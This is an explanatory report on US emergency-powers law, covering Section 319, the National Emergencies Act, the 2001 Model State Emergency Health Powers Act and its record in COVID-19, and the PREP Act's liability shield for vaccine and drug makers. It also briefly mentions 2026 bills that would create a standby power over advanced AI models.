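# US pandemic emergency statutes, their record in COVID-19, and what they suggest for AI emergency laws

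## Standby emergency powers in US health law before 2020

A standby power is one that a legislature writes into law in advance but that can be used only after an official makes a specified finding or signs a declaration. United States law contains well over a hundred of them, on subjects from military reserves to hospital billing. The central one in public health is Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. It allows the secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to determine that a public health emergency exists, which expands what federal agencies may do for up to 90 days at a time. Before 2020, secretaries used it mostly for hurricanes. In January 2020 the secretary invoked it for COVID-19, and other officials soon issued declarations under related statutes. The record of those declarations is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because in 2026 members of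 Congress introduced bills that would create a standby power over advanced AI models.

Congress writes emergency powers into law in advance partly because the Constitution gives the president no general authority to act in an emergency. A president who wants extraordinary powers usually has to find them in a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health Service Act* (2020). In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills because no statute authorized it. Powers written in advance are also available on the first day of a crisis, whereas a flood or an epidemic may do much of its harm before Congress can pass a new law. Legislators can also debate the limits of those powers before anyone is frightened.

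The long-standing objection to standby powers comes from that same steel case, in which Justice Robert Jackson warned that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies his warning to recent presidents. An official who gains authority by declaring an emergency has a reason to conclude that one exists and that it is continuing.

How well a statute guards against this depends on its terms. These include what facts or finding must exist before anyone can use the power (the trigger), who decides, which powers the decision releases, how long they last, and whether Congress must receive notice. They also include whether anyone can end the emergency against the wishes of the official who declared it, whether a court can review the finding, and who bears the loss when an emergency measure injures someone. Two laws that look alike can differ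 greatly on these points, as Section 319 and the National Emergencies Act do.

### State and federal health powers

Most of the powers people associate with epidemics belong to the states. Under its police power, the general authority to make laws for health, safety and welfare, a state can close schools and businesses, isolate the sick and license doctors. The federal government has no equivalent, because Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution grants it, such as regulating interstate commerce and spending money. Federal health law therefore consists largely of grants, payment rules, product approvals and border controls. A governor can declare a health emergency under state law without waiting for HHS. Virginia, California and Texas did so during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009–2010, according to the emergency-management publication Domestic Preparedness.

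A federal emergency declaration does not override state medical licensing, according to *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. In an emergency, HHS can let Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pay a doctor licensed in another state, but the state where the doctor wants to practice still decides whether to allow it. Congress also deferred to states and tribes when it amended Section 319 in 2013. The amendment allowed state health workers on federally funded programs to move temporarily to emergency duty, but only if the governor or a tribal organization asked, and generally only if the workers volunteered.

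### Section 319

The operative part of Section 319 is a single paragraph in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*. It lets the secretary act on either of two findings: that a particular disease or disorder has created a public health emergency, or that such an emergency "otherwise exists". The statute gives significant outbreaks of infectious disease and bioterrorist attacks as examples of the second.

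The statute does not define "public health emergency" or set a threshold of cases, deaths or spread. Its "otherwise exists" wording is close to circular, since it makes the existence of an emergency the test for finding one. No drafter can list every future threat, and the open wording lets a secretary respond to a hurricane that has shut hospitals as readily as to a new virus. But almost nothing in the text would allow an outsider to show that a secretary's decision was wrong.

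The secretary alone makes the decision, without needing a governor's request or the president's signature. The secretary must first consult "such public health officials as may be necessary", but decides which officials are necessary and has no statutory duty to follow or publish their advice.

A determination ends when the secretary declares the emergency over or after 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Congress first passed a public health emergency section in 1983 and replaced it in 2000 with a version that had no expiry date. An amendment of June 2002 added the 90-day limit and applied it to any emergency already running. The same amendment allows the secretary to renew a determination "on the basis of the same or additional facts", so the secretary need not show that anything has changed or got worse. There is no cap on the number of renewals, so in practice the secretary can keep a determination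 in force indefinitely by signing a renewal every three months.

Section 319 requires that Congress receive written notice within 48 hours of each determination and renewal, but gives it no other formal role. Congress has no vote on whether the emergency continues and no fast procedure for ending it, so it would have to pass an ordinary law, which the president could veto. The section also does not mention court review or provide a way to compensate people harmed by emergency measures.

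As HHS interprets the law, the determination gives the secretary only modest powers. The secretary may "take such action as may be appropriate", which on its face could include drastic measures, but HHS has read the phrase as permission to make grants, sign contracts and support investigations, consistent with the secretary's other legal powers. The list of powers in ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* is long but mild. The secretary may extend deadlines for reports that grantees owe to HHS, hire temporary staff without competitive examinations, adjust what Medicare pays for certain scarce drugs, and loosen the rules on prescribing controlled substances by telemedicine if the Drug Enforcement Administration agrees. Nothing on the list allows the secretary to confine a person, close a business or ban a product. The protection from lawsuits is also narrow. For the first 90 days,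 certain volunteer health professionals are subject only to the liability law of the state where they are deployed. Makers and providers of emergency medical products get far broader immunity under a separate statute, the PREP Act of 2005, which requires its own declaration.

A determination also brings little money by itself. Section 319 establishes a Public Health Emergency Fund and authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" for it. But an authorization only permits spending, and the Fund holds nothing until Congress appropriates money for it. Since 2019 the secretary has been able to use any money in the Fund when an emergency is only likely, without a formal determination. The secretary has never needed a determination to use several of the most useful federal powers, such as sending out medicines and equipment from the Strategic National Stockpile or deploying federal medical teams.

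The most valuable relief that a determination by the secretary can make available is a set of waivers under Section 1135 of the Social Security Act. Lee, Lister and colleagues (2021) explain in *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic* that these waivers also require the president to have declared an emergency or disaster, under either the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act, the main disaster-aid law. With both declarations in place, HHS can relax the conditions that hospitals must meet to receive payment from Medicare and from Medicaid, the insurance program for people on low incomes. Hospitals have generally had to request particular waivers, and the agency that runs the two programs has decided case by case. Some waivers also have short time limits, such as the one suspending penalties for breaches of certain patient-privacy rules, which lasts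 72 hours from when a hospital starts its disaster plan.

Section 319 sets a very loose standard for determining that an emergency exists, but the determination has rather mild consequences, which makes the loose standard easier to defend. Those consequences have grown while the standard has stayed just as vague, because other statutes refer to a Section 319 determination and each new cross-reference adds another consequence. By July 2020, the Congressional Research Service could list 16 sections of permanent federal law that a determination might activate, not counting the temporary provisions that Congress had just passed for COVID-19.

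### The National Emergencies Act

The same survey found 117 sections of federal law that a presidential declaration of national emergency could activate, many more than a declaration under Section 319 could. Every presidential declaration must now follow the procedure in the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which creates no emergency powers itself but regulates the use of powers in other statutes.

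The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) traces the Act to the work of a special Senate committee in the early 1970s. The committee set out to study what would happen if Congress ended the only national emergency known to be in force, which Truman had declared in 1950. It found three others still in force, concerning a banking crisis, a postal strike in 1970, and currency and trade controls in 1971. Nobody had ended them because no law required anyone to review them. Congress responded by terminating the powers that rested on old declarations, after a two-year delay, and by setting rules for new declarations.

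Like Section 319, the Act does not define its key term, "national emergency". Its requirements are procedural. The president must publish the declaration and send it to Congress at once. The declaration activates no emergency powers until the president names the specific statutes that officials will use. The president must also report every six months on what the emergency has cost. An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, during the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends that notice to Congress.

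Congress also required each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, and set deadlines for any resolution to end one: 15 days in committee and a floor vote within three days after that. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that the bill would force Congress to come to grips with emergencies periodically, but it did not. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reviewed the Iran emergency in two successive six-month periods around 1980. After those reviews, the Congressional Research Service found no public record of any such meeting until a member of the House introduced a termination resolution in the 109th Congress of 2005–2006. Both houses now treat the six-month provision as an opportunity to vote, and they seldom use it.

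The stronger check was Congress's power to end an emergency by resolution, but it lost most of its force after a Supreme Court ruling in an immigration case. As passed in 1976, the Act let Congress use a concurrent resolution, which takes effect when simple majorities in both houses approve it and never goes to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held such devices unconstitutional. They are called legislative vetoes because they let Congress alter what the executive may do without presenting a law for the president's signature. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution instead, which the president can veto.

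Under the 1976 wording, 51 senators and 218 representatives could end an emergency outright. Since 1985 the same majorities can only send a resolution to the president, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference, since a majority of Congress and a determined president would reach an impasse under either procedure. That is hard to accept given the extra votes now needed. He was more convincing in saying that the Court had left Congress no sound way to keep the older method, and that Congress could still refuse to fund what it disliked. But by February 2025 only one of the 16 termination resolutions that members had submitted had become law, the one that ended the COVID-19 national emergency in 2023, which President Biden signed.

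Because termination is so difficult, whether an emergency ends depends mostly on the annual renewal, which takes one short notice. In July 2020, 36 national emergencies were in effect. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists a renewal as recent as November 2025. Some emergencies do lapse. One, over Russian uranium from dismantled weapons, expired in 2013 when no renewal notice appeared, but President Obama had already declared a new emergency that protected the same property.

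Courts have filled only part of the gap. Diamond observes that judges often treat a challenge to the declaration itself as a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. They are more willing to ask whether a particular measure exceeds the statute the president relied on. The Supreme Court struck down President Biden's student loan relief and, in February 2026, President Trump's global tariffs on that ground. The wording of each statute therefore matters a great deal, because when a statute requires only an emergency declaration before a power can be used, a court that will not review the declaration has almost nothing else to review.

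### How secretaries used Section 319 before COVID-19

ASPR's public list of Section 319 determinations begins in August 2005, with Hurricane Katrina, and contains 54 entries through the end of 2019, excluding renewals. The true number is somewhat higher, because the list includes renewals of a few emergencies whose original determinations are missing. Hurricanes and tropical storms account for 44 of the 54. Katrina alone led to 12, some for states as far inland as Utah and Colorado. Floods, tornadoes and a wildfire account for six more. Although the text of Section 319 refers to outbreaks and bioterrorism, the power was used during this period mainly to help hospitals and clinics cope with bad weather, usually in one or two states and for one 90-day period.

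One entry involved no disaster. On January 16, 2009, the secretary made a determination for the presidential inauguration, four days before the ceremony. A finding that an emergency "exists" fits awkwardly with an event that has not yet happened, and it shows how little the undefined term "emergency" constrains the secretary.

Only three entries concern disease or drugs. The secretary declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza in April 2009, renewed it four times and let it lapse in 2010. A determination for the Zika virus, which covered only Puerto Rico, began in August 2016 and was renewed three times. The opioid emergency, declared in October 2017, has lasted far longer than either. Addiction and overdose had been building for years and had no foreseeable end. Secretaries renewed the determination eight times before 2020 and were still renewing it in June 2026. Section 319 allows this because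 the same facts are enough for each renewal.

According to FEMA's *Disaster Declarations for Past Biological Incidents in the United States*, no president declared an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act for SARS in 2003, H1N1 or Zika, the three outbreaks that came closest to a rehearsal for COVID-19. When the new coronavirus reached the country in January 2020, federal officials had long used Section 319 for storms and had used it nationwide once for a pandemic, but they had no experience running the disaster-aid system for a disease.

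## The 2001 model state emergency health law: drafting, critics, adoption and use in COVID-19

Governors and state health officials issued most of the orders that closed businesses and kept people at home in 2020, acting under state emergency laws. Many states had revised those laws by drawing on the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act (the Model Act), a draft statute that public health lawyers offered to state legislatures in late 2001. Critics on the left and the right said it invited abuse. COVID-19 tested whether they were right, although governors also relied heavily on disaster laws decades older than the Model Act.

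### Drafting after the anthrax letters

On October 4, 2001, doctors confirmed that a Florida man, Robert Stevens, had inhaled anthrax. Someone was mailing the bacteria, and five people died. Gostin (2002), in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, recounts that within days the general counsel of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the Center for Law and the Public's Health for a model emergency law. The Center, which Lawrence Gostin directed and Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities ran jointly, posted a first draft on October 23 and a revised one on December 21.

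The ideas behind the draft predated the attacks. In April 2001, experts in public health and national security met near Chicago to discuss state powers against bioterrorism, and HHS (2001) described the draft as the product of a six-month process led by the CDC. Gostin was already working on a broader model public health law, but that project was moving too slowly to meet the political demands of that autumn. Sue Blevins, who ran the Institute for Health Freedom, saw a hidden agenda in this history. In *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, Blevins (2002) pointed to a 1999 law review article that had already set out a plan for changing public health law.

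That article, which Gostin co-wrote, did argue for reform, for reasons that had little to do with terrorism. States had passed their health laws one disease at a time, so officials might lack a power against one disease that they had against another. When drug-resistant tuberculosis spread through large cities in the 1990s, many statutes did not let officials require patients to take their medicine under observation. Many of these laws also predated modern due process rules and gave people in quarantine little protection.

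The drafters took most of their wording from existing statutes, partly to show they were not inventing radical powers. They adapted the definition of an emergency from Colorado law. The provisions on declaring and ending an emergency drew on Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act and other laws. HHS told states they could adopt all or part of the text.

### Declaring and ending an emergency

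The December text of *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Center for Law and the Public's Health, 2001) sets a far more specific trigger for a public health emergency than Section 319 does. An illness or health condition must pass two tests to qualify. Officials must believe that it is caused by bioterrorism or by an infectious agent or toxin that is new or was previously controlled or eradicated. It must also be highly likely to kill many people, to leave many with serious or lasting disabilities, or to expose the population widely to something that could seriously harm many people later. States could add natural disasters and chemical or nuclear incidents, which appear in brackets as options.

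The Act sets no figure for "large number" or "high probability", which leaves the governor room for judgment. But this definition would not cover a presidential inauguration, for which the health secretary used Section 319 in 2009, or a long-running addiction crisis. According to Gostin, senior federal and state officials asked for a lower threshold and the drafters refused.

The governor alone declares the emergency. The governor must first consult the state's public health authority unless the situation calls for prompt action, as an outbreak usually will. The order must state the nature of the emergency, the area it covers and the conditions that caused it. The governor may then suspend rules on how the state conducts its business, move staff and functions between departments, and call out the state's militia.

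An emergency lapses after 30 days unless the governor renews it under the same standards, and there is no limit on renewals. The governor must end the emergency on finding that the danger has passed. The legislature can also end it at any time by a majority vote in both chambers if it makes a similar finding. Until the *Chadha* ruling, Congress had a similar power over national emergencies, which the president could not veto. The Model Act does not mention a governor's veto, and this omission mattered in 2020.

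### Property, quarantine and liability

During an emergency, health officials may close or evacuate any building that they have reasonable cause to think endangers public health. They may take over supplies and premises, ration food and fuel, and require a hospital to provide services as a condition of keeping its license. The text published by the Center for Law and the Public's Health requires the state to compensate owners for property it takes for its own use. It must pay the usual rate for compulsory purchase, but owners of seized medical supplies receive only the cost of production. Owners receive nothing for a building that officials close as dangerous. Gostin defended this distinction as settled constitutional law, and argued that a duty to compensate for every closure would deter officials from protecting the public.

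Officials may also order examinations, vaccination and treatment. They can put anyone who refuses into quarantine (for people who may have been exposed) or isolation (for people who are infected). Both must use the least restrictive means that will stop the disease spreading, which can include confinement at home. The state must provide food, medicine and a means of communication.

Officials normally need a court order before confining anyone. If delay would seriously hamper efforts to contain the disease, they can confine people immediately by written directive, but must ask a court for approval within ten days. The court must hold a hearing within five days of the request, and can postpone it for up to ten more, so a person could wait 25 days for that hearing. But anyone confined can ask for release sooner. The court must decide within 48 hours whether to hear the case and, if it agrees,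 schedule a hearing within another 24 hours. An order lasts at most 30 days before officials have to justify it again, and the state pays for a lawyer for anyone who lacks one.

The Act makes the state immune from claims for deaths, injuries or property damage that result from following its provisions. The governor, state officials, and private contractors and helpers working at the state's request are also immune, unless they are grossly negligent or commit willful misconduct. Private parties lose this immunity if they helped cause the emergency. The Act provides no fund for people injured by a vaccine or by a mistaken quarantine, so most of them would bear their own losses.

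### The critics and the second draft

Groups that seldom agreed objected to the Act. George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, made the best-known academic case against it in *Bioterrorism, Public Health, and Civil Liberties* (2002). He argued that the powers were much too broad, that health officials might be the wrong people to run the response to every kind of attack, and that federal law should govern quarantine for bioterrorism. He also rejected the premise that safety required sacrificing civil rights, since there was no evidence that doctors or the public would refuse to cooperate.

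The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accepted that states needed new laws, but its *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* objected that a governor could declare an emergency without a judge's involvement. It also warned that the privacy rules were weak and that officials had in the past used quarantine against particular racial groups. The law professor Jonathan Turley gave an example from 1900, when California officials used the quarantine power mainly against the Chinese community. Turley (2002) argued that the new element in the Model Act was "unchecked authority", because courts and legislatures had been able to oversee earlier emergency measures.

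On the right, the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons said the Act would turn governors into dictators. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of conservative state legislators, opposed it and tracked its progress state by state. Blevins objected to the power to make doctors give vaccines against their conscience and noted that the first draft had listed firearms and alcohol among the goods officials could ration.

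Several of these criticisms were aimed at the October draft, and the December revision addressed some of them. The October draft let the legislature end an emergency only after 60 days and by a two-thirds vote. The most important change in December was to let the legislature do so at any time by a simple majority. The drafters also excluded diseases already established in the population from the definition of an emergency, after community groups warned that a governor might use the Act against people with HIV. The ACLU continued to say that the definition covered HIV and AIDS, which is hard to reconcile with the December wording.

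Some changes were smaller than they looked. The revision dropped the mention of guns and alcohol but kept a power to ration "other commodities". It removed the criminal penalties for disobeying orders on vaccination or treatment, but breaking quarantine or isolation remained a crime, as the libertarian publisher FEE pointed out. Gostin wrote, incorrectly, that it had also removed the penalties for disobeying isolation orders. Annas called the new version a modest improvement that left every fundamental problem in place.

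Gostin replied that most of these powers already existed in state law and that the Act added protections that many states lacked. A governor had to meet a strict definition of an emergency, the legislature could overrule the governor, and courts could stop illegal measures. "There is little more that any law could do to prevent abuse of power", he concluded. This was a strong answer to the claim that the Act created a dictatorship, but it was weaker on long emergencies, because the drafters could have required the legislature's consent for any renewal, as some state laws already did.

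### Why the adoption counts differ

According to Gostin, 36 states and the District of Columbia had introduced bills based on the Model Act by October 1, 2002, and 20 states and the District had enacted a version or were about to. A few months earlier, Blevins had quoted much lower figures from ALEC, which counted bills in 24 states and laws in only three (New Mexico, South Dakota and Utah).

Part of the gap is due to timing, since more states acted over the summer, and the rest to what each side counted. Gostin included any law that the Model Act had influenced, in whole or in part, so a state could qualify by copying a few sections into an existing statute. He listed Wisconsin as an adopter, while ALEC listed it among the states that had shelved or defeated the proposal. Tracking by the Center for Law and the Public's Health shows that another figure sometimes attributed to the Model Act,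 133 bills of which 48 passed, is for the broader model law that Gostin wrote afterwards.

The number of states that had a separate declaration for health emergencies is a more useful measure for COVID-19. The Network for Public Health Law's *Emergency Declaration Authorities Across All States and D.C* (2022) found that 35 jurisdictions had one. It links to the pages of governors who left office by early 2019, so it describes the law roughly as it stood before the pandemic. Not all 35 took theirs from the Model Act, and Hawaii, which Gostin counted as an adopter, is not among them. About half the states probably entered 2020 with some of the Model Act's language in their laws, and very few with all of it.

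### Which laws governors used in 2020

Governors acted quickly and in much the same way despite differences in their statutes. *Following the Science?*, a study of stay-at-home orders, found that 42 of the 50 governors had issued them within 19 days. Sunshine (2024) explains that some states have a single disaster declaration covering every kind of hazard, while others have several, each activating different powers. Maryland's governor declared both a general emergency and a health emergency in March 2020. Georgia's governor declared the state's first public health emergency the same month. Massachusetts relied on a civil defense law from 1950, and Michigan on statutes from 1945 and 1976.

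New York considered a bill based on the Model Act in 2002 but had no such law when COVID-19 arrived. Its legislature hurriedly gave the governor broad new powers, and the state then ran its response largely by executive order. *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics* describes a report that urged New York to pass an emergency health powers act drawing on the Model Act. The paper suggests that the state might not have needed to improvise if clear authority had been written in advance.

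The most carefully written part of the Model Act provides court hearings, deadlines and free lawyers for individuals or groups whom officials confine because of possible exposure. These protections had little bearing on the COVID-19 measures that affected most people. Stay-at-home orders covered whole populations regardless of exposure, and governors issued them under general emergency powers without going to court first. The drafters had prepared for a smallpox or plague attack in which officials would trace and separate the exposed. The main remaining safeguards on stay-at-home orders were expiry dates, the legislature and lawsuits by those affected.

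Business owners bore much of the cost of closures, as they would have under the Model Act. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that the state's temporary closure order was not a taking of property that required compensation. Relief came mainly from separate spending laws that Congress passed during the crisis.

### Expiry dates, legislatures and courts

Expiry dates alone did little to shorten emergencies. The governors of Maryland and Georgia renewed theirs roughly every month until the summer of 2021. A 30-day limit has some value because the governor must decide again and sign the renewal, but it leaves that decision to the person who holds the emergency powers.

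Limits worked better where a governor needed the legislature's consent to continue an emergency. Wisconsin's definition of a public health emergency is very close to the Model Act's, but an emergency there ends after 60 days unless the legislature extends it. Governor Tony Evers avoided the limit by declaring new emergencies over the same pandemic. When the legislature revoked one in February 2021, he declared another the same day. On March 31, 2021, eight months after the first repeat declaration, the state Supreme Court ruled 4-3 in *Fabick v. Evers* that he could not do this without the legislature's approval.

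A strict limit in one emergency statute has little effect if another statute grants the same powers without it, as happened in Michigan. A 1976 law required the legislature's approval for an emergency to continue after 28 days, and the legislature stopped giving it at the end of April 2020. Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued under a 1945 law that had no time limit. In October the state Supreme Court held that her authority under the 1976 law had expired in April, and it struck down the 1945 law by four votes to three because it gave the governor too much lawmaking power. Within days the state health department reissued many of the restrictions under the public health code.

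Pennsylvania's experience showed the weakness in the Model Act's main safeguard. Its disaster law, like the Model Act, let the legislature end an emergency by majority vote, and in June 2020 both chambers voted to do so. The state Supreme Court ruled in *Wolf v. Scarnati* that the resolution had to go to the governor, who could veto it. The US Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision had imposed the same requirement on Congress 37 years earlier. A state that copied the Model Act's termination clause could therefore need a two-thirds vote to override a veto, the threshold the drafters thought they had removed. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that emergencies end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and a simple majority can end them sooner.

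North Carolina, another state on Gostin's list of adopters, had a similar struggle. Opponents brought several lawsuits over Governor Roy Cooper's powers, and Republican legislators argued that emergency law was meant for short, acute events such as hurricanes. The governor's veto limited what the legislators could do, according to *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response*. Courts did not always side with challengers, and in December 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously upheld the governor's use of the 1950 civil defense law.

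This record supports only some of the critics' predictions. Turley and the ACLU were right that checks on governors would be the central problem, although the worst gaps were often in older laws that the Model Act was meant to improve on. Their concern about vague triggers proved less important, since COVID-19 would have met almost any definition of a health emergency in March 2020, and the dispute was over when it stopped meeting one. Fears of forced treatment did not come true. States that required COVID-19 vaccination generally made it a condition of work or attendance, and did not physically force people to be vaccinated or quarantine them for refusing.

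Annas was confident that the public would cooperate, and it did in the first weeks of the pandemic, but less so later. By the spring of 2021, anger at governors and health officials was so intense that some officials were receiving personal threats, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021). This anger counts against any plan that assumes steady public support for emergency orders over a year or more. It does not refute Annas, because he also thought that heavy use of compulsion would damage trust in health agencies.

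### Legislatures cut back the powers

Medical Xpress (2021), citing data gathered at Temple University, reported that the number of states with new laws limiting the emergency authority of governors or state health officials rose from 11 in June 2021 to 19 by early November. Legislators in 48 states had introduced such bills that year. ALEC, which had opposed the Model Act in 2002, now had its own model law, the Emergency Power Limitation Act. LSSC's *An Emerging Threat to Public Health Authority* (2021) traced some of the bills to it.

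The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023), also at Temple, counted 1,531 bills on emergency health authority between January 2021 and May 20, 2022, of which 191 became law in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Those totals include measures that expanded powers as well as measures that restricted them, so they do not mean that 43 states cut back powers. In the same data, the Petrie-Flom Center (2023) found 539 bills to limit public health authority. It also found that 12 states had enacted 30 measures to stop cities and counties from taking their own emergency steps.

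Some of these laws end an emergency unless the legislature extends it, which addresses the failure seen in Wisconsin and Michigan and still lets the governor act on the first day. Others ban a particular measure, such as local mask rules, however dangerous the next disease is. The Network for Public Health Law, which opposed the restrictions, warned in its 2021 report that they would lead to preventable deaths. This warning is more plausible for bans than for time limits, and it will remain largely a prediction until another serious epidemic.

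In 2023 the Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states to draft legislation for them, approved a successor, the Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act. It focuses on the governor's power to declare a health emergency and issue orders under it, the part of state law that the pandemic strained most. The Commission had time to draft the act after the emergency and could learn from three years of litigation, whereas Gostin's team had only 19 days to write the 2001 act, during an anthrax attack.

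## The PREP Act of 2005: how the liability shield was built

The Model Act protected states and their helpers from lawsuits over emergency measures. In December 2005 Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (the PREP Act), which gave similar but broader protection to those who make, distribute or administer emergency medical products. It lets the health secretary sign a declaration that stops almost anyone injured by a vaccine, drug, test or device from suing over it. Supporters of the PREP Act feared that manufacturers would not supply a pandemic vaccine if every injury could lead to a lawsuit. Manufacturers had held back a vaccine for that reason in 1976.

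### Swine flu and smallpox

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that Bruce Dull of the CDC warned in a January 1976 memo that liability problems might drive vaccine manufacturers out of business. Manufacturers were alarmed by *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a 1974 case in which an appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who caught polio after receiving a live-virus vaccine. The court held that Wyeth, the manufacturer, had not given adequate warning of the risk. Wyeth had packed a printed warning in its shipping cartons, and experts had testified that the vaccine did not cause the baby's polio. Some health officials doubted that lawsuits threatened the vaccine supply, and one recalled that companies had been leaving the business for years for unrelated reasons.

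Within weeks, a new swine flu virus infected army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. The book's *Liability* chapter describes how the campaign nearly stalled. In June an insurance trade association told officials that the four manufacturers would get no liability cover for the vaccine. Insurers worried less about large awards than about the cost of defending lawsuits, since 200 million doses might lead to millions of claims. The manufacturers kept their vaccine in bulk and put off bottling it until Congress acted. Congress then made the federal government liable in the companies' place, as Chief Judge Stapleton explained in a later case.

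The 1976 swine flu campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the feared pandemic never came. Sencer and Millar (2006), two insiders, write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the manufacturers' demand for liability protection made the public think something was wrong with the vaccine. Officials halted vaccinations in December after finding what looked like too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government had also taken on unlimited liability. *Products in a Pandemic* says this led Congress to choose a different system for childhood vaccines in 1986, with capped payments and no need to prove fault.

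Congress returned to the 1976 approach in 2002, as the government prepared for a possible smallpox attack. It made the manufacturers and administrators of smallpox vaccine immune from lawsuits but let injured people sue the federal government instead (Cohen 2005, *Pandemic Flu Liability Limitation Legislation*). In 2003 Congress added payments for medical costs, lost income and deaths. Unlike the PREP Act, the 1976 and 2002 laws left most injured people with someone to sue.

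### What the secretary must find and declare

The secretary may issue a PREP Act declaration after determining that a disease or other threat to health is a public health emergency, or that there is "a credible risk" of it becoming one. The U.S. Code does not define either condition. The credible-risk condition allows the secretary to protect a product before anyone falls ill, which makes sense for vaccines that companies must develop and stockpile in advance. But a secretary could find some risk of a future emergency in almost any serious disease. A declaration does not require a Section 319 determination.

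The statute names only one factor the secretary must consider, which is the desirability of encouraging companies and others to develop, make and use the product. The secretary does not have to weigh the interests of people the product might injure, or find that companies would hold back without immunity.

The secretary must publish the declaration in the *Federal Register*. For each product, the declaration must state the diseases, population, area and period covered, and whether immunity is limited to particular means of distribution. The secretary may include everyone in the country and set any end date, so a PREP Act declaration, unlike a Section 319 determination, can last for years without renewal. The secretary has extended immunity for many COVID-19 products to the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025). The secretary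 can amend a declaration at any time, but cannot retroactively remove protection for products that people have already used.

Congress receives a written explanation within 30 days but has no vote. The statute also bars every federal and state court from reviewing the secretary's decisions about a declaration. Representative David Obey complained in the Congressional Record (2005) for December 22 that someone who thought a declaration illegal could only ask the secretary to reconsider or ask Congress to change the law. The trigger is as vague as the one in Section 319, but a finding under the PREP Act can take away a person's right to sue.

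A declaration also displaces state law. While it is in effect, no state may enforce a requirement on matters such as a covered product's safety, labeling or distribution if it differs from or conflicts with the requirements that apply under the Act. The same applies to state rules about who may prescribe or administer the product, and the secretary can add categories of people to those the Act covers. Section 319 leaves medical licensing to the states, but during COVID-19 HHS used the PREP Act to authorize pharmacists to vaccinate children despite contrary state laws.

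### Who and what the shield covers

The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) lists four requirements for immunity: the defendant must be a covered person, the claim must be for a loss, the loss must have a causal relationship with the use of a countermeasure, and that countermeasure must be a covered one.

Covered persons include manufacturers, their suppliers and parent companies, and distributors, from airlines to retail pharmacies. They also include health workers who prescribe or give the product, and "program planners", meaning state and local governments, tribes and others who run or advise on a program to distribute it. Their employees have the same protection, and so does the United States.

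A covered countermeasure can be a drug, a device, or a vaccine or other biological product used against a pandemic or epidemic, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, authorized it for emergency use or allowed research on it. Products that treat the side effects of another countermeasure also qualify. A separate category covers defenses against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents, and in 2020 Congress added certain respirators. A product can qualify even if it has been on sale for decades.

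"Loss" means any type of loss, including death, physical or emotional injury, fear of injury, property damage and business interruption. The loss can be causally linked to any stage, from a countermeasure's design and clinical testing to its marketing and use. *The PREP Act* (Lipp, 2021), a guide for defense lawyers, illustrates how far this might extend with an example from the COVID-19 declaration, which asserted that the Act would bar a claim that a store's poor crowd control caused someone to slip and fall while getting a countermeasure there.

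Immunity applies only if the product was used during the declared period and against the declared disease, though the law presumes it was used against that disease unless someone proves otherwise. Health workers and program planners are protected only if the recipient belonged to the declared population and had the required connection to the declared area, or if they could reasonably have believed so. Manufacturers and distributors are immune even if the recipient met neither of these conditions.

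### The willful misconduct exception

The only exception to immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose", knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. A company that shipped a batch it knew might be contaminated to meet a deadline would probably have been reckless, but recklessness is not enough to meet this standard. Cohen compared the Act with other federal laws that limit lawsuits, such as those protecting volunteers and food donors, and found that many of them allowed claims for gross negligence.

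The plaintiff must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The statute also requires the secretary to write regulations that further narrow the definition of willful misconduct.

Health workers and program planners also have a complete defense if they followed the secretary's directions or recommendations and reported the injury to health authorities within seven days of learning of it. Manufacturers and distributors have a different defense. Conduct regulated by federal drug or public health law, as theirs usually is, cannot count as willful misconduct unless the government has taken enforcement action that ended in a penalty or remedy, such as a conviction, a civil payment or a recall. An injured person's case against a manufacturer may therefore depend on enforcement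 by the same government that recommended the product.

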